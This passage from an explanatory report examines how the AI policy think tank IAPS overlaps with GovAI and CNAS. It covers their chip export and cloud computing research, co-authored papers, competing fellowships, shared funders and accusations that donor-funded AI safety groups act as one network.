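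Fist, Burga and Chilukuri thanked Aarne and Grunewald for feedback on the December 2024 paper. In a February 2024 comment on the chip export rules, CNAS (2024) cited both IAPS's original smuggling report and the joint paper that followed it.

IAPS wrote in a short web summary, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, that CNAS had released the 2025 paper "in collaboration with" it. The acknowledgements in the 2023, December 2024 and 2025 papers mention no joint programme or standing agreement between the two think tanks. Although IAPS's phrase could mean a formal partnership, the acknowledgements fit a looser arrangement in which a few researchers worked together and CNAS published the results. Fist's move to IFP may have weakened that arrangement, since Fist was the only CNAS author on more than one of the papers.

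## How does IAPS overlap with GovAI, and where does it stand in Washington?

IAPS and GovAI share funders, some authors and a pool of recruits. Both work on compute governance (policy on AI chips and data centres), but mostly on different questions. Their work overlaps more in a newer field, outside scrutiny of AI companies. In Washington, IAPS works with think tanks with differing politics. Critics have accused donor-funded AI safety groups of acting as one network, though the best-known attacks targeted other groups.

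### GovAI's route from Oxford to Washington

Two years after its start at Yale, GovAI became part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity. It left in 2021 because its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at the AI company DeepMind and, as GovAI told supporters at the time, the university would not let him hold both jobs. GovAI then became a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that sponsored several groups much as RP sponsors IAPS. Its first full year as an independent organisation was 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI has already made the kind of separation that IAPS planned for 2026.

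IAPS and GovAI are now about the same size. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the year before, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. IAPS expected to spend about $10 million in 2026 and to end that year with about 50.

GovAI and IAPS have also opened offices in each other's cities. GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025, ran its first Washington fellowship that October and has since opened an office there. IAPS, which built its reputation in Washington, now has an office in London. Their main audiences still differ. IAPS writes mainly for Congress and federal agencies. GovAI's researchers advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out the risks the companies will not accept, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

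### Who does what in compute governance

Researchers at GovAI helped make the basic case for regulating AI through chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments can regulate computing power because large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can withhold chips, officials can count them, and only a few companies make them. Algorithms have none of these properties, since anybody can copy a file. IAPS mostly accepts this argument and works on what follows from it.

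GovAI has also done more on compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as described in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but any fixed threshold would still catch more models each year as computing power gets cheaper. Regulators need to know how many models they will have to supervise, so GovAI's researchers have forecast how many would exceed various thresholds through 2028.

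IAPS and GovAI overlap most on cloud computing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and help governments enforce rules on those customers. Lennart Heim was then at GovAI, and Tim Fist co-wrote all four of the CNAS papers on chips.

IAPS took up cloud computing through its work on export controls, which do not clearly cover renting restricted chips remotely. A Chinese company that cannot import 10,000 chips could rent 10,000 in a Malaysian data centre. In 2026 IAPS reported that Chinese developers were already renting US computing power on the scale needed for leading models. It recommended that BIS publish a rule on cloud computing and proposed a series of steps for tightening it. It also advised on the scope of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would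 give BIS clear authority over such rentals. GovAI had earlier explained why cloud companies can act as gatekeepers, and IAPS's work concerns what BIS should require of them.

IAPS specialises in export enforcement. Besides its work on smuggling and location verification, it has studied whether high-end gaming chips weaken export controls, using three scenarios in which a buyer stockpiles the chips. It has also proposed a pilot to test whether language models could help BIS classify goods, a routine step in licensing exports.

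GovAI has studied the commercial side of the chip trade. In December 2025, its researcher Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found that the totals were similar. Energy was cheaper in the US, but construction cost more and permits took longer. Michael called the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre that large in the Emirates. If the estimates are roughly right, US companies are going there for other reasons, such as subsidies or protection against delays at home. An official deciding whether to license chips for a Gulf data centre could use this finding to judge the benefit of the export, and IAPS's work on smuggling to judge its risk.

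Staff changes may explain the division of the field better than an agreement would, since neither organisation appears to have announced one. Heim has moved to RAND and is now only an adjunct fellow at GovAI, according to GovAI's *Team* page. GovAI named risk management, threat modelling, US policy and economics as its research priorities for 2026. It did not list compute separately, though some of its US policy work touches on it, while IAPS has a whole team for compute.

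### The papers they wrote together

Researchers from IAPS and GovAI have co-written papers since 2023, usually in large groups. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) sets out what outsiders need in order to check the most capable language models. Eight of its ten authors were at GovAI. IAPS and CNAS appear on the paper only because Joe O'Brien listed IAPS alongside GovAI and Anderljung listed CNAS alongside GovAI.

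Anderljung and colleagues listed six requirements: access to the model, a searching attitude, scrutiny in proportion to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. By a searching attitude they meant looking for unknown problems instead of only running standard tests, which a company can learn to pass. They cited Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. For independence, they said developers must give up some control over who evaluates a model, what the evaluators may examine and what happens to the results. They wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny before a company released a leading model.

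Five months later, Kolt, Anderljung and eight co-authors proposed what AI companies should report. The group included Asher Brass of IAPS, Anderljung and Heim of GovAI, and Thomas Woodside of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. A developer would give the government details of its training runs, safety tests and safeguards. Other developers would see only the material on risks and safeguards, and only if they contributed their own. For example, a company that found its model could help with cyberattacks would warn its competitors without revealing how it had trained the model. The group acknowledged that safety information is hard to separate from trade secrets, because a technique for making a model safe can be both.

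Two later papers dealt with international cooperation:

- Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment and Claire Dennis of GovAI led a 2024 paper on how governments and the UN could reach scientific agreement about AI's risks. Renan Araujo and Oliver Guest of IAPS were among the coauthors, according to IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*.
- Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed splitting the international AI summits in two. Leading AI countries and companies would discuss the governance of advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss AI's public benefits. Guest was one of 30 authors, with Anderljung and Dennis for GovAI. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, also took part but gave the University of Oxford as an affiliation.

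Both groups also contributed to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which assesses four areas of safety research for the dangers of working with a rival, such as leaking sensitive information. The paper suggests that verification methods and shared protocols might be suitable for cooperation.

These papers are good evidence that the researchers know each other, but weaker evidence of an institutional partnership. IAPS supplied one author in ten on each of the first two papers and one in thirty on the summit paper, which states that being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with every recommendation. The summit paper reappeared online in January 2026 but dates from around the Paris summit of February 2025, so it is not evidence of new collaboration.

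IAPS and GovAI now duplicate each other's work most on the subjects of the first two papers. In 2026 IAPS proposed a single standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, which would cover the rules in California, New York and the EU. GovAI's risk management team planned that year to study how companies could comply with new legal requirements in the same three places. IAPS also published five principles for contracts between AI companies and outside evaluators who work on the companies' premises. GovAI had already developed a framework for outside reviews of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Some duplication may be useful, because a legislator can compare two answers. But the two groups draw on the same funders and often the same earlier work, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups.

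### How people move between them

Only a few people have publicly documented roles at both IAPS and GovAI. Jamie Bernardi was a fellow at GovAI before becoming one at IAPS in 2024. Vinay Hiremath, from the same IAPS cohort, took a post at GovAI in London after his fellowship, according to IAPS. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, completed a GovAI fellowship before joining the 28-person cohort listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

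The links among senior staff matter more. Abraham Rowe, the treasurer on IAPS's new board, had joined GovAI as director of operations in June 2025. GovAI's team page no longer listed Rowe in late November 2026, so the two roles may not have overlapped for long, if at all. Michael Aird, who co-wrote IAPS's first report on chip smuggling, is a GovAI affiliate and now directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI.

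### Two competing fellowships

Both organisations train people who want to enter AI policy, and both accept very few applicants. IAPS chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025, or about one in 190, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). GovAI received 18,000 applications that year for cohorts in London and Washington. Its annual report gives the number of fellows as 74 in one place and 81 in another, so between one in 220 and one in 240 applications succeeded. Many people probably applied to both organisations, so adding the totals would overstate how many people are interested in such careers.

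The programmes offer similar terms in Washington for 2027. The details come from IAPS and from GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

| | IAPS | GovAI in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 22 to May 14 | January 18 to April 9 |
| Location | Washington, London or remote, after two weeks in Washington | Washington |
| Stipend | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | $21,000 plus travel support |
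| Project | Usually part of a supervisor's existing work | The fellow's own choice |

An ordinary IAPS fellow in Washington would receive the same pay as a GovAI fellow. The two fellowships overlap by almost seven weeks, so nobody could do both full-time. They differ mainly in the work. GovAI's fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose their own research question. IAPS usually assigns fellows to projects its staff or partners have already started, which gives them less freedom but may bring them closer to a pending policy decision.

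The 2026 IAPS cohort also shows who the institute wants to reach. Ten of its 28 members were senior fellows, including a serving Marine Corps pilot and a former US Army official who had overseen personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Other members had worked for the Pentagon, a congressional committee on China and the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies.

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Its 2025 graduates went to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. IAPS has published where all 12 of its 2024 fellows went next. Three joined The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit that had supervised some of the cohort's projects. Others went to RAND, Microsoft and the Institute for Progress, where Fist works. Judging by the employers it names, GovAI sends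 more of its people to AI companies than IAPS does. That helps governments and companies hire staff who understand each other, but it also supplies companies with people who know how regulators think.

### IAPS among Washington's AI policy groups

Most of the groups IAPS works beside do research. RAND is much larger and older than IAPS and has long worked for the US government, and one of its AI researchers has mentored IAPS fellows. Shaun Ee, who led the growth of IAPS's outreach to US policymakers, has also published with RAND and the Brookings Institution, according to Lawfare's *Shaun Ee*. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, sits on GovAI's board, which gives GovAI a closer formal link to CSET than IAPS is known to have.

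IAPS has partnered with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). According to IAPS, its own Erich Grunewald and FAI's Samuel Hammond argued in *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* that Congress should give BIS more money. Republicans are more likely to support a bigger regulator when a conservative think tank also calls for one, and rivalry with China gave both groups a reason to want it. GovAI has also worked with FAI. Its researcher Sam Manning wrote a piece for FAI on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs.

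Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, so it can lobby for bills without the limits that apply to charities. RP and GovAI are 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying but can publish research, brief congressional staff and answer an agency's request for advice. For example, an IAPS researcher might explain to a Senate office how a location check works, and an ARI lobbyist might then ask the senator to vote for it, though a staffer who hears both may not see much difference.

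IAPS's research came close to advocacy when it advised the Trump administration. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted to the White House science office, IAPS asked for a study of location verification, tighter controls on Nvidia's H20 chips and a joint federal task force on chip smuggling. IAPS says the final plan reflected its recommendations on location verification and research priorities. The White House received more than 10,000 responses, so others may have asked for the same things.

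In the submission, IAPS also called for a whistleblower programme at BIS, funded by penalties on violators. It sent the submission on March 14, 2025, almost four weeks before senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The submission supports IAPS's claim to have contributed to that bill better than its joint papers with CNAS do, although Senate staff may already have been drafting the bill.

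### Are these groups one network?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellowships drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that licensing rules meant to prevent catastrophe would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the programme served one view of AI. IAPS, which launched that year, was not the article's main subject.

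By 2025, the White House and industry were making the charge. That October, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company shared the administration's aim of American leadership in AI and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies. OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits that criticised it, seeking information about their funding. Some called this intimidation and denied that OpenAI's rivals were behind their work. The best-known subpoenas went to campaign groups such as Encode and The Midas Project, not to research institutes like IAPS.

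The charge has some basis in the case of IAPS and GovAI. They share a main funder, their researchers write together, and people move between them and their donors. GovAI says that Coefficient Giving and Longview have submitted projects for fellows on its "applied track" to work on. A congressional office that consulted IAPS, GovAI and a former fellow of either could think it had heard three independent opinions, even though all three had learned the subject from much the same people.

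It is harder to show that anyone directs this network. A central planner would probably not have paid for two fellowships that compete for the same applicants in the same city, or for two teams studying the same reporting laws. IAPS's work with FAI and GovAI's effort to recruit fellows from both political parties also suggest that the network is not closed to outsiders. The more likely danger is that people with similar training and the same donors will make the same mistakes without coordinating.
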